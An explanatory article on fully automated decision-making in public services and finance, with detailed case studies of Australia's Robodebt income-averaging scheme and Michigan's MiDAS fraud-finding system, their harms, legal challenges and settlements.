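# Fully automated decisions in healthcare, welfare and finance and their effects on well-being

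## What a fully automated decision is, and why some services shape well-being

Public agencies, hospitals, insurers and banks use software to make some of their decisions about who receives money, treatment or credit. A decision about a person is fully automated if it takes effect without a human judging the individual case, even though people wrote the software, chose to install it and may have typed in the applicant's details.

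The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), points out in its draft guidance *What is ADM?* (2026) that automated decision-making (ADM) does not have to involve a complex algorithm or artificial intelligence. The stakes depend on what is being decided. A wrongful refusal, meaning the denial or withdrawal of something the person had a right to, may leave a claimant unable to pay the rent or a patient without treatment.

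### From advice to no human at all

Automation comes in degrees. In the least automated cases, software advises and a person decides. The ICO's draft guidance on Britain's version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has been late a set number of times. A personnel manager then reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. For the manager's involvement to count as meaningful, the ICO expects the manager to understand the system and its limits, weigh the relevant data and have the authority to change the result. The manager must review every case before the result reaches the employee. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some cases unreviewed.

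Human involvement is nominal when a person formally signs or issues a decision but lacks the time, information or power to change it. For example, a recruiter might receive a ranked list from screening software and reject everyone below a line without opening an application. Wagner, in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls such arrangements "quasi-automation", with the human as a rubber stamp on an otherwise automatic process. Organisations can end up with these arrangements without realising it. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions in recruitment. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the employers did not realise this.

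A fully automated decision is made without human involvement. For example, a bank's software profiles a customer's spending and repayments and immediately decides whether to offer a higher credit limit. No employee sees the case unless the customer challenges the outcome.

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a decision that a person merely rubber-stamps also counts. The Act replaced the UK version of Article 22 of the GDPR, and its test has applied since 5 February 2026 (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*). In *When is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) draws on research into migration and asylum systems to argue that legal definitions of this kind fit real practice badly, because so much software assists officials rather than replacing them. Her argument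 is strong if officials mostly go along with the software. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, gives some reason to expect that they do.

People can also intervene in an automated process. An official or clinician may have an override, the power to replace the algorithm's result in an individual case. In a human review, a person examines the case before or after the decision takes effect. An appeal is a challenge by the affected person, made within the organisation or to an independent body. Its usefulness depends a good deal on who has the burden of proof, the duty to supply the evidence that settles a disputed case. An appeal is of little practical use to someone who must disprove a computer's figure with payslips from years ago.

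How common full automation appears to be also depends on how it is defined. In *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), the ICO cites a survey in which 1% of UK businesses handling digitised personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported automated decision-making in 2024. In finance, where such systems are well established, only 2% of the uses were fully autonomous. The ICO suspects that the overall figure is low partly because many organisations label their systems "decision support". By November 2025, British public bodies had listed more than 100 algorithmic tools on an official register, including risk scoring for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The register also includes tools that only influence a decision, so it does not show how many decisions are made without a human.

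### Rules, scores and learned models

The degree of human involvement is one question and the kind of software is another. A fixed rule is an instruction that people wrote down in advance: pay the benefit if income is below a given amount. A statistical score combines several facts about a person, each with a weight that analysts usually estimate from past cases. In its simplest form the score is

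S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where each x is a fact, such as the number of missed payments, and each w is the weight on that fact. A learned model is the product of machine learning: software searches past data for whatever pattern best predicts an outcome, and the pattern may be too tangled for anyone to write out in a line. The border between scores and learned models is soft. Lenders can produce credit scores with decision trees, for instance, a machine learning technique that sorts people through a series of branching questions.

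Any of these can produce a decision without human review. A score becomes a fully automated decision once someone adds a cut-off, such as "refuse if S is below 600", and removes the person who used to review the score before the decision letter went out. Even a one-line rule can stop a family's income this way, while a sophisticated model may only advise a doctor.

The ICO has changed its position on whether applying a fixed rule counts as automated decision-making. Its earlier guidance, *What is automated individual decision-making and profiling?*, included an exam that a computer marks against a pre-set pass mark. Under the 2026 draft, a system that only applies a simple rule makes no decision of its own, such as one that accepts the payment cards a shop has chosen in advance. The question is still unsettled, as *AdTech 3.0* (2026), an ICO report of 13 November, lists the guidance on automated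 decisions as forthcoming. The distinction matters little to the person affected, because a sound rule applied to a wrong income figure can harm them as much as a bad prediction, and no one has judged their individual case either way.

The kind of software affects what goes wrong. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, sorts automation by where the rule comes from. When officials wrote the rule, programmers may mistranslate it into code, or settle its ambiguities themselves and so make policy without authority. The software also cannot take account of facts that its designers did not foresee. In one case the chapter recounts, an assessor filled in a form that would determine a sick amputee's entitlement to a state-funded caregiver, and recorded no foot problems.

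A computer that imitates past human judgements can copy their faults while appearing objective. When it predicts an outcome instead, the problem is often the choice of outcome. Barocas and his co-authors cite research by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues on an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its developers had it predict health care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients cost less than equally sick patients of other races, partly because they received less care. The algorithm therefore understated how much they would benefit from extra care, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

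### Services that change how people live

A video service that picks the next film from a viewing history also decides without a human, but a bad pick leaves hardly anyone worse off. Marketing research has a concept that helps explain why benefits, care and credit are different: the transformative service, whose purpose or effect is to change people's well-being. Service researchers had mostly measured satisfaction, market share and profit. In *Transformative service research*, Anderson, Ostrom and colleagues (2013) proposed studying how a service affects the well-being of its users, the employees who deliver it and the communities around them.

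The article covers financial services, health care and social services. People use financial services throughout their lives, from a first credit card to a mortgage and a pension, but low-income customers often lack access to them or the knowledge to choose well. Patients feel vulnerable because they lack medical knowledge, and they seldom challenge decisions about their own health. Disadvantaged patients are the least likely to do so. Social services depend directly on public policy, and clients who feel badly treated often keep quiet for fear of retaliation. In each sector the customer tends to have less expertise and less control than the provider, which makes errors hard to spot and even harder to correct. The article is a research agenda, so it gives reasons to look for effects on well-being but does not estimate their size.

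Anderson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of well-being. Eudaimonic well-being is the realisation of a person's potential, under which they list access to services, literacy, health, smaller disparities between groups, power and respect. Hedonic well-being is happiness, satisfaction and the absence of fear, strain and stress. For decisions about benefits, care, insurance and credit, the useful dimensions are health, material security (income, housing, freedom from debt), mental state, autonomy (control over one's own life) and dignity (being treated as someone whose account of the facts deserves a hearing). Each needs its own measure because they can change independently. A claimant who wins back a benefit after six months has recovered the money, but a count of successful appeals does not measure the months of worry.

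### The case for automation

Human decision-makers also do a lot of harm. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which lenders applied stricter loan criteria to business owners from ethnic minorities, and reports of caseworkers who talked people out of applying for assistance or kept to arbitrary rejection rates. A fixed rule in software leaves less room for this because it works the same way each time, regardless of whether anyone dislikes the applicant.

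Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan consider this consistency a serious moral good because similar people should receive similar decisions, and because people can plan their lives around an institution only if they can foresee its behaviour. Automation may also force policymakers to make their goals explicit. Barocas and his colleagues describe a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang of American housing assistance rules, which found that authorities ranked veterans above households with especially heavy rents and rarely stated their reasons. Anyone building a predictive system for the same purpose would have had to state the goal.

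Speed also matters, especially to claimants with no other income, and so does cost. By its own estimate, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31 by using algorithms to detect Universal Credit fraud. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, add that automated administration can work at any hour and in any place, and that it frees officials for unusual cases that need judgement and empathy. Each agency decides whether to use the time it saves on hard cases or to employ fewer officials.

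These advantages depend on the rule being a good one. A coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes, in an example from Barocas and his co-authors, applies a bad rule consistently. Scale can also make errors more harmful. A prejudiced caseworker harms the people on one caseload, whereas a faulty rule or an out-of-date database quickly harms everyone the system covers. In a British government survey, 91% of adults had concerns about computers making important decisions without human input, though this figure doesn't measure how often those decisions are wrong.

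### How automated decisions do harm

Data can also reintroduce prejudice. In *Algorithmic Pollution*, information systems researchers Marjanovic, Cecez-Kecmanovic and Vidgen (2021) argue that much of the harm arises before the decision, when an organisation reduces a person to a limited set of recorded attributes. They describe four practices.

Organisations use proxy and inferred data in place of the facts they need. A hiring algorithm called Evolv used the distance between home and workplace to estimate how long an employee would stay, and predicted that people living within five miles would stay 20% longer. Other systems infer something about a person's health from a relative's medical status. Such guesses do little harm in advertising, but in health care they may prevent a patient from getting treatment.

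Poor historical data is another source of harm. Records go out of date and preserve the biases of the people who made them, so a model that learns from past decisions can repeat and worsen old disadvantages. Scoring and ranking then turn the result into a label, such as "high-risk patient", which the person often cannot see and therefore cannot dispute. Marjanovic and colleagues cite a report that almost 400,000 people in Chicago had a police risk score without knowing it.

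The last practice is passing data and scores from one service to another. Employers feed credit scores into hiring algorithms, although the link between credit history and ability to work is doubtful. In Britain, the credit agency Experian offers local government its Mosaic software, which sorts the population into demographic segments. Its uses there include assessing the risk posed by defendants in court cases, so crude categories that are adequate for marketing end up influencing decisions about someone's liberty. Marjanovic and colleagues call the result "networked harm". It is hard to remedy because the law mostly deals with one injury and one culprit at a time.

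They use the term algorithmic pollution for the unjustified, unfair, discriminatory or otherwise harmful effects of automated decisions on individuals, groups and society. They mean "pollution" literally, and place automated decisions in a tradition of legal scholars and anthropologists who wrote about social pollution, such as racial discrimination, long before the word came to mean smoke and sewage. They add that a decision can help make its own label true. For example, a student whom a system marks as failing may later become an unsuccessful job applicant, and the next system then has that on record.

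Marjanovic and colleagues rely on published research and reports rather than their own measurements, so they can name mechanisms but cannot tell how often each one operates or how much it reduces well-being. Many of their examples also come from policing and criminal sentencing, where an officer or a judge usually still acts on the score, although their definition of an automated decision excludes any human involvement. A focus on data can also miss harm from other sources, such as a harsh policy that software carries out exactly as written. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties are at best loosely connected to what happens to people, and that any judgement of harm must consider the organisation and the politics around the system.

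Marjanovic and colleagues would probably accept much of that, since they too reject a purely technical cure. They propose five kinds of remedy:

- **Prevention** means questioning full automation itself in these services and having people and software decide together, with the organisation responsible for the outcome.
- **Detection** would rest on a society-wide system through which affected people report harm.
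- **Redress** deals with individual cases and requires someone to trace a bad decision back to the data behind it. As a first step, organisations could publish what data trained their systems and what it leaves out.
- **Mitigation** works at the level of society, through an independent regulator in continuing dialogue with civil society.
- **Education** is for managers, developers and policymakers, who tend to overrate the objectivity of data, and for the citizens they serve.

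The paper argues that prevention should aim to eliminate harm, with no level treated as acceptable. This standard is hard to apply, because human caseworkers do not meet it either, and an agency that switched off a flawed system might go back to something worse. The paper's main preventive measure also assumes that the person working beside the software will notice its mistakes and have the authority to correct them. On redress, the paper leaves the questions of how to assess a harm and who should answer for it to other disciplines, as outside its authors' expertise.

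## Robodebt: averaged income turned into welfare debts in Australia

Before 2015, a computer at Australia's welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with the income that employers had reported to the tax office, and an officer investigated the worst mismatches. The scheme known as Robodebt removed the officer from most cases. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used it to demand money from hundreds of thousands of current and former recipients, usually on the assumption that they had earned their wages in equal fortnightly amounts. The software followed a fixed rule, with no statistical score or learned model, and anyone with a calculator could reproduce its results.

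Much of what is known about the scheme comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. It heard 115 witnesses and made 57 recommendations. The Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview of its findings in full.

### How a year's wages became a debt

Australians who are out of work, studying or on low pay can claim income support from Centrelink, which was part of the Department of Human Services at the time of Robodebt. They declare their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight, so that they get help when their income is low. The tax office had less detailed information. Employers told it how much each worker had earned and over what period, but they could give the period as the whole financial year.

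The process that joined these two sets of records ran as follows:

1. The department obtained each recipient's earnings from the tax office, as the employer had reported them.
2. Software compared them with what the recipient had declared to Centrelink.
3. If the figures differed, the department sent the person a letter or an online message with instructions to go to a website and explain the difference.
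4. If the person did not reply, agreed with the employer's figure or failed to explain the gap, the software divided the earnings evenly among the fortnights in the employer's period. For a full year, that meant 26.
5. Wherever the averaged amount was more than a recipient could earn before losing benefit, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty.
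6. The department collected the debt by cutting current benefits or by requiring former recipients to agree a repayment plan. If they did not respond, it could call in debt collectors and take their tax refunds.

Confirming an employer's figure could count against people even when it was correct. Some confirmed it because it was what they had earned that year, and nobody warned them that the department would then spread it over fortnights in which they had not worked. Because of software faults, the system also sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same wages twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients had little chance of spotting such errors.

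Under the old system, officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, required the employer to supply detailed pay records. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income. Robodebt normally dropped all of these checks. The department deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters to force people online, and told its officers to send callers back to the website.

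Robodebt shifted the burden of proof to recipients. People had to document earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn that they had claimed benefits. A lawyer quoted in the Law Society Journal explains that Centrelink could lawfully recover an overpayment only if it was satisfied that the person had been overpaid in a particular fortnight, which an annual income figure cannot establish.

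The degree of automation varied over the four years. Services Australia, the department's successor, lists four versions under different names, beginning with a manual one in 2015. Officers handled the cases in that version, but they still raised a debt from the tax data alone when someone did not answer. After the online version failed badly, the department hired many temporary staff to answer enquiries. They could help people through the process, but the averaging rule stayed in place until November 2019.

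### A worked example

The error is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less half of any income above $200. For a fortnightly income y, the entitlement is

B(y) = 500 − ½ × (y − 200) when y is above 200,

and $500 when y is $200 or less. It never falls below zero.

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no other income. Centrelink pays her $500 a fortnight, $6,500 in all, which is what the law provides, so she owes nothing.

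Her employer reports $26,000 for the financial year. The software divides by 26 and gets $1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. At that income her entitlement would be

B(1,000) = 500 − ½ × 800 = $100.

She appears to have been overpaid $400 in each of 13 fortnights, so the department raises a debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200. The penalty brings the debt to $5,720, although she declared everything correctly.

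If the employer had reported the exact dates of her job, the same software would have divided the $26,000 across 13 fortnights in which she made no claim, assigned $2,000 to each, and found no debt. Averaging also causes no error when someone earns the same amount in every fortnight of the period. In September 2019, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence that the recipient had a steady income over periods that precisely matched those the employer had declared.

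Many people on income support do not meet those conditions. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the commission, points out in The Conversation that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have a stable income all year. This is especially true of students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. The system was meant to help people move between work and benefits, and those who did so were the most exposed to the error.

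### How many people and how much money

The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from about 867,000 possible overpayments in three past financial years. But a mismatch between two databases is not necessarily an overpayment, and officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years.

In September 2016 the department went from a trial with around 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as the number of files officers had previously reviewed in a year. The trials had shown that only about 40% of people made contact after a notice. Others had moved house, no longer checked their online account, or assumed that their dealings with Centrelink were over. The department could therefore have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76%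 of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

Estimates of the scheme's scale differ. In 2020 the government promised to refund debts based wholly or partly on averaged income, which meant paying back $746 million to about 381,000 people, and it wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, a Senate committee report, put the illegitimate debts at $1.73 billion and the number of people at about 433,000. Eureka Street gives the Royal Commission's figures as 526,000 people and a net cost to the government of $565.2 million, instead of the promised saving. The number of people who received refunds is probably the most reliable figure, since it counts people the government owed money.

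Even so, the 381,000 people had not necessarily all received the right benefit. Irregular wages are hard to declare correctly, and some people had been overpaid. The government dropped the debts because averaging could not prove them, and it did not establish what each person had actually earned. The refunds therefore measure how much money the department took without lawful proof, but they are less informative about how many people had owed nothing.

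### Distress and deaths

Losing a few thousand dollars seriously harms the material security of someone on a low income, and the refunds came years later. Effects on mental state are harder to measure. The commission wrote that Robodebt "made many people feel like criminals" and that it traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". Even people who could disprove the debt went through the stress of gathering evidence, which was slow and exhausting. Others paid money they did not owe because they were in no condition to dispute it.

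Several bodies with different interests reached similar conclusions. In a submission to the commission, the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists emphasised the traumatic effect on recipients (Broker Daily, *Stress, anxiety, and suicide*, 2023). The judge in the first class action referred to "financial hardship, anxiety, and distress" (Recanati, *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, 2024). The Senate committee added that the scheme had made many people less willing to deal with government services, which is itself a harm if it keeps them from claiming help later.

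The BBC's *Robodebt* reports that the commission found at least three known suicides as a result of the scheme and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". In the weeks before Rhys Cauzzo took his own life in January 2017, debt collectors sent him six letters, phoned him 13 times and texted him, according to The New Daily (2023). They were pursuing a debt of $17,000 that the government later reduced to zero. Jarrad Madgwick was 22 when he applied for unemployment benefit in 2019 and learned that he had a debt of just under $2,000. His mother gave evidence that he believed he would receive no payment because of the debt, Riotact reports.

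Cauzzo's mother told the commission that the Robodebt debt had made existing mental illness worse, the Deniliquin Pastoral Times reported. Suicide Prevention Australia also says the scheme aggravated risk factors for suicide. Both accounts support the view that the scheme contributed to deaths, which is enough to condemn it even if it was not their only cause.

The total number of deaths caused by robodebt is hard to establish, because many Centrelink customers were already at risk of suicide and some deaths among those who received notices would have had nothing to do with the notices. *Morrison government was warned "robodebt" would cause harm, especially in Indigenous communities*, in the National Indigenous Times, reports that Alan Tudge, a former minister responsible for the scheme, said Centrelink's social workers deal with about 5,000 referrals a year for customers at risk of suicide.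 The figure also shows that the government was sending unexplained demands for money to a group it knew to be vulnerable. Osborne, in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*, reports the commission's finding that the deaths may have led to internal reviews of individual cases but never to a systemic review by either department.

The findings on distress rest mainly on testimony and submissions, which can show that the scheme harmed particular people, and how, but cannot give a rate of depression, anxiety or suicide. To estimate those rates, researchers would have to compare people who received averaged debts with similar welfare recipients who did not. The department sent its notices in weekly batches, so researchers could in principle compare people who received theirs early with those still waiting.

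The effect of automation is also hard to separate from the effect of the policy. Officials chose to treat averaged income as proof, and the manual version of 2015 already did so. Debt collectors made the phone calls, and ministers spoke of welfare recipients as likely cheats, though the commission heard that fraud was minuscule. Automation let the department apply a bad rule to 20,000 people a week, and it removed the officer who would have called the employer and learned that the woman in the example had been out of work for half the year.

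### Why tribunal rulings did not stop it

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, knew about the legal problem before Robodebt started. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with a law based on actual fortnightly income. In February 2015 Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, signed a document noting that the plan would need new legislation. By 3 March officials had prepared a proposal for Cabinet that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. Any such law would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years before, and Parliament might well have refused to pass it.

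Recipients who disputed a debt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed government decisions. Some members set Robodebts aside because averaging alone could not show what someone had earned in a given fortnight, and so could not establish a debt. But few cases reached the tribunal. *Part II* of the collection *Money, Power, and AI* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) includes an estimate that the tribunal corrected only 0.05% of Robodebts, or one in 2,000. To appeal, a person had to work out from barely intelligible documents that something was wrong, and then have the confidence to challenge it.

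Human Services could have learned from the few people who appealed to the tribunal. The law required the head of Social Services to apply government policy with due regard to the tribunal's relevant decisions. Officials who thought a ruling was wrong could appeal to a higher level of the tribunal, and the two departments had agreed rules for deciding when to do so. Human Services did neither. It followed the tribunal's order in the individual case, looked for other evidence of that person's income, and kept averaging everyone else's. Because the tribunal did not publish its decisions at this first level, the department could ignore them without attracting much notice. The chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's collection concludes that this form of review failed because the government "gamed it".

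The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, did not stop the scheme either. When he asked Social Services about the legal position during a 2017 investigation, the department gave him a new in-house opinion that supported averaging "as a last resort" and cited no law. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 document and said the scheme had since changed, which was untrue. His report concluded that the online system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited the report in response to critics for the next two years.

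In 2018 a tribunal member held that averaging was unlawful, relying on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member. This time Human Services did refer the ruling to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for an opinion. The firm's draft, delivered that August, said the law did not permit officials to determine entitlement by averaging tax data, but the draft was never finalised or acted on.

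In 2019 two recipients, Masterton and Amato, asked the Federal Court to review their debts. The department recalculated Masterton's debt to nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. After getting advice from the Solicitor-General, it settled Amato's case with a court declaration that averaged income data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement was formalised, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone.

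The commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions involving significant points of law, and that Services Australia alert senior officials to such rulings. Both measures are meant to help officials correct the rule behind a wrong debt as well as the debt itself.

### The settlements

Recipients launched a class action on the day of the November 2019 announcement. The government settled a year later, on the morning the trial was due to start. In 2022 group members received about $112 million, on top of the refunds and cancelled debts. The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In 2024 they asked to reopen the case, arguing that the first settlement was too low given this evidence.

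The Federal Court approved a second settlement on 23 June 2026. It is worth $548.5 million and, according to The New Daily (2026), is the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Of this, $475 million is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) proposed paying $71.25 million of the compensation to the company that funded the litigation, which would reduce the average to about $3,200. The Commonwealth admits no liability.

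Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. The notice proposed fixed payments of $750 to $1,750 for most people whose money the government had taken for unlawful debts. Those who never paid would get $350 to $1,000, and only with evidence that the debt had caused or contributed to some other loss. Under an individual assessment, claimants can receive up to $50,000 for personal injury, including psychiatric illness. They need supporting material from a doctor and must show that the debt "materially contributed" to the illness. Bereaved people can claim under a similar test if the debt contributed to a death and the death contributed to a psychiatric illness of their own. Contribution is a realistic standard for harms with several causes, although claimants must again document events from long ago.

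Fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, a page last updated in October 2026. Payments based on individual assessments should start in mid-2028, almost twelve years after the online system became fully operational. The Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* sets out the government's promise to exempt the payments from tax and from benefit income tests, which might otherwise have cut benefits that had already been wrongly reduced.

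### The investigation of officials

Holmes put her findings about certain individuals in a sealed chapter and referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission at first declined to investigate, as Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from "robodebt"* reports, and opened its inquiry only in April 2025. The results came out on 11 March 2026.

The anti-corruption commission found that two public servants had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. According to Information Age, she told him that the 2014 legal advice concerned a different proposal from the one the government later carried out. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.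 SBS News' *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that it attributed his failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) reads the report as clearing him of the Royal Commission's allegation that he misled Cabinet.

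The commission is not referring Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It judged that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because criminal courts cannot use key admissions made during its investigation. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, the responsible ministers, Gallagher, Rowland and Plibersek, said that all investigations were complete and that the government would now publish the sealed chapter.

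### The promised law on automated decisions

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions in public services. It said that people affected should have a clear path to a review, departments should explain their systems in plain language on their websites, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to monitor and audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use.

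In its November 2023 response, the government committed itself to rather little, agreeing only to consider a framework, as iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports. It held a public consultation from November 2024 to January 2025. An August 2025 update to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024) says only that the responses will inform how the government carries out the recommendation. In July 2026 the government again gave the Attorney-General the job of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

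Without a general law on automated decisions, Parliament sets the rules separately in each statute. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a computer system needs express authority from Parliament before it can make an administrative decision under legislation. Robodebt would have had difficulty meeting this requirement. But Parliament can grant the authority in broad terms. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would let computers make "evaluative determinations", including decisions that call for discretion or judgement. An article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) accepts that humans do not always decide better than machines but objects that the bill removes many of the protections that apply when a human decides.

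Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill in September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, give people a quick route to review, and guarantee human oversight and an override in high-risk cases. In The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), she argues that the government has carried out neither of the commission's recommendations on automation, and points to a home care algorithm whose results assessors could not change. According to an article on Chaney's website (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still consulting on its own framework.

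In January 2026 the Information Commissioner's office published a check of the websites of 23 federal agencies with authority to automate decisions, and only four disclosed that they did so. Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* that a new duty under privacy law to disclose automated decisions takes effect on 10 December 2026. The duty should make it easier for people to find out that software has decided their case, but someone like the woman with the $5,200 debt would still need a person with the power to cancel it.

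## MiDAS: automatic fraud findings against unemployed workers in Michigan

Before Robodebt began, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency was already averaging people's wages and using the results to accuse them of fraud. Its computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live on 1 October 2013. Until August 2015, MiDAS could take a case from the first suspicion to the seizure of a tax refund without any official judging the case.

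The software reached its verdicts through fixed chains of if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, a ruling in one of the lawsuits over MiDAS, describes the system as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". FAST Enterprises, a software company, built the system around rules the agency supplied. CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, managed the project and advised the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought doing so too punitive. CSG did want an examiner to review each decision the software recommended, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval.

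### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an overpayment and an intentional false statement or omission that caused it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in its December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* that MiDAS had no way to determine whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency.

Most of the data came from employers, who reported each worker's pay by quarter. The agency asked them to break it down by week. If an employer did not, the software spread the total evenly over the 13 weeks, which carried the same risk of error as Robodebt's averaging. Khadija Cole's notice listed earnings of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. The agency calculated an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706 in total, and added a penalty of four times that total, for a bill of $23,530.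 Other cases began when an employer objected that the claimant had quit rather than been laid off.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information and why they believed they were entitled to benefits, with a list of answers to choose from. Claimants received a fraud finding if they picked "I needed the money", even after answering no to the first question, or if they replied that another person had filed or certified the claim for them. Unlike an older form, the questionnaire did not state the facts behind the agency's suspicion or warn that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud, although CSG had recommended clearer wording.

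Many people never saw the form. The agency posted it to an online account and sent a generic email that did not mention fraud or eligibility. MiDAS searched up to six years back, so the form often went to people who had stopped claiming and had no reason to log in. If claimants had chosen paper, the software mailed the form to their last known address, even after the post office had returned earlier letters sent there.

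If a claimant did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, the logic tree recorded that they had knowingly misled the agency. The penalty was usually double the overpayment if that was below $500 and four times the overpayment otherwise, plus interest of 1% a month. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, and the notices did not mention that the agency could accept a late appeal for good cause. If no appeal arrived, MiDAS demanded payment and then intercepted state and federal tax refunds. If these did not cover the debt, the agency took part of the person's wages.

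Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that he had advised against the fraud decision trees and that his advice "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* says that the director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, had the automatic findings switched off around August 2015, after staff told her that the system found fraud too often. A month later, a US Department of Labor official wrote to her that an automated system may not make such findings. She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the regulations. The department's formal report in November found that the practice broke federal law, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

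### What the state's reviews found

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from the agency's first review, in 2016. That review covered 22,427 of 53,633 flagged cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). Later accounts have misreported the review. An explainer from the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) gives 93% as the error rate of the whole system, and *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a survey of lawsuits, credits the review to the state's Auditor General.

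The Auditor General reported that judges hearing appeals of the computer's fraud findings upheld only 8%, reversed or dismissed 64%, and sent 22% back to the agency, according to The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan’s jobless benefits program*. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who don't, so these figures are weak evidence of how many of the other findings were wrong.

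The agency next reviewed cases in which its staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim results. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), published that August, gives final results for both kinds of case.

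| Results published | Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The August figures are the most useful because they cover all 62,784 unappealed findings from the period. The agency reversed 43,928 of them, or 70%, according to the Small Business Association of Michigan's published count. The table leaves out another 4,955 cases that the agency had settled through appeals.

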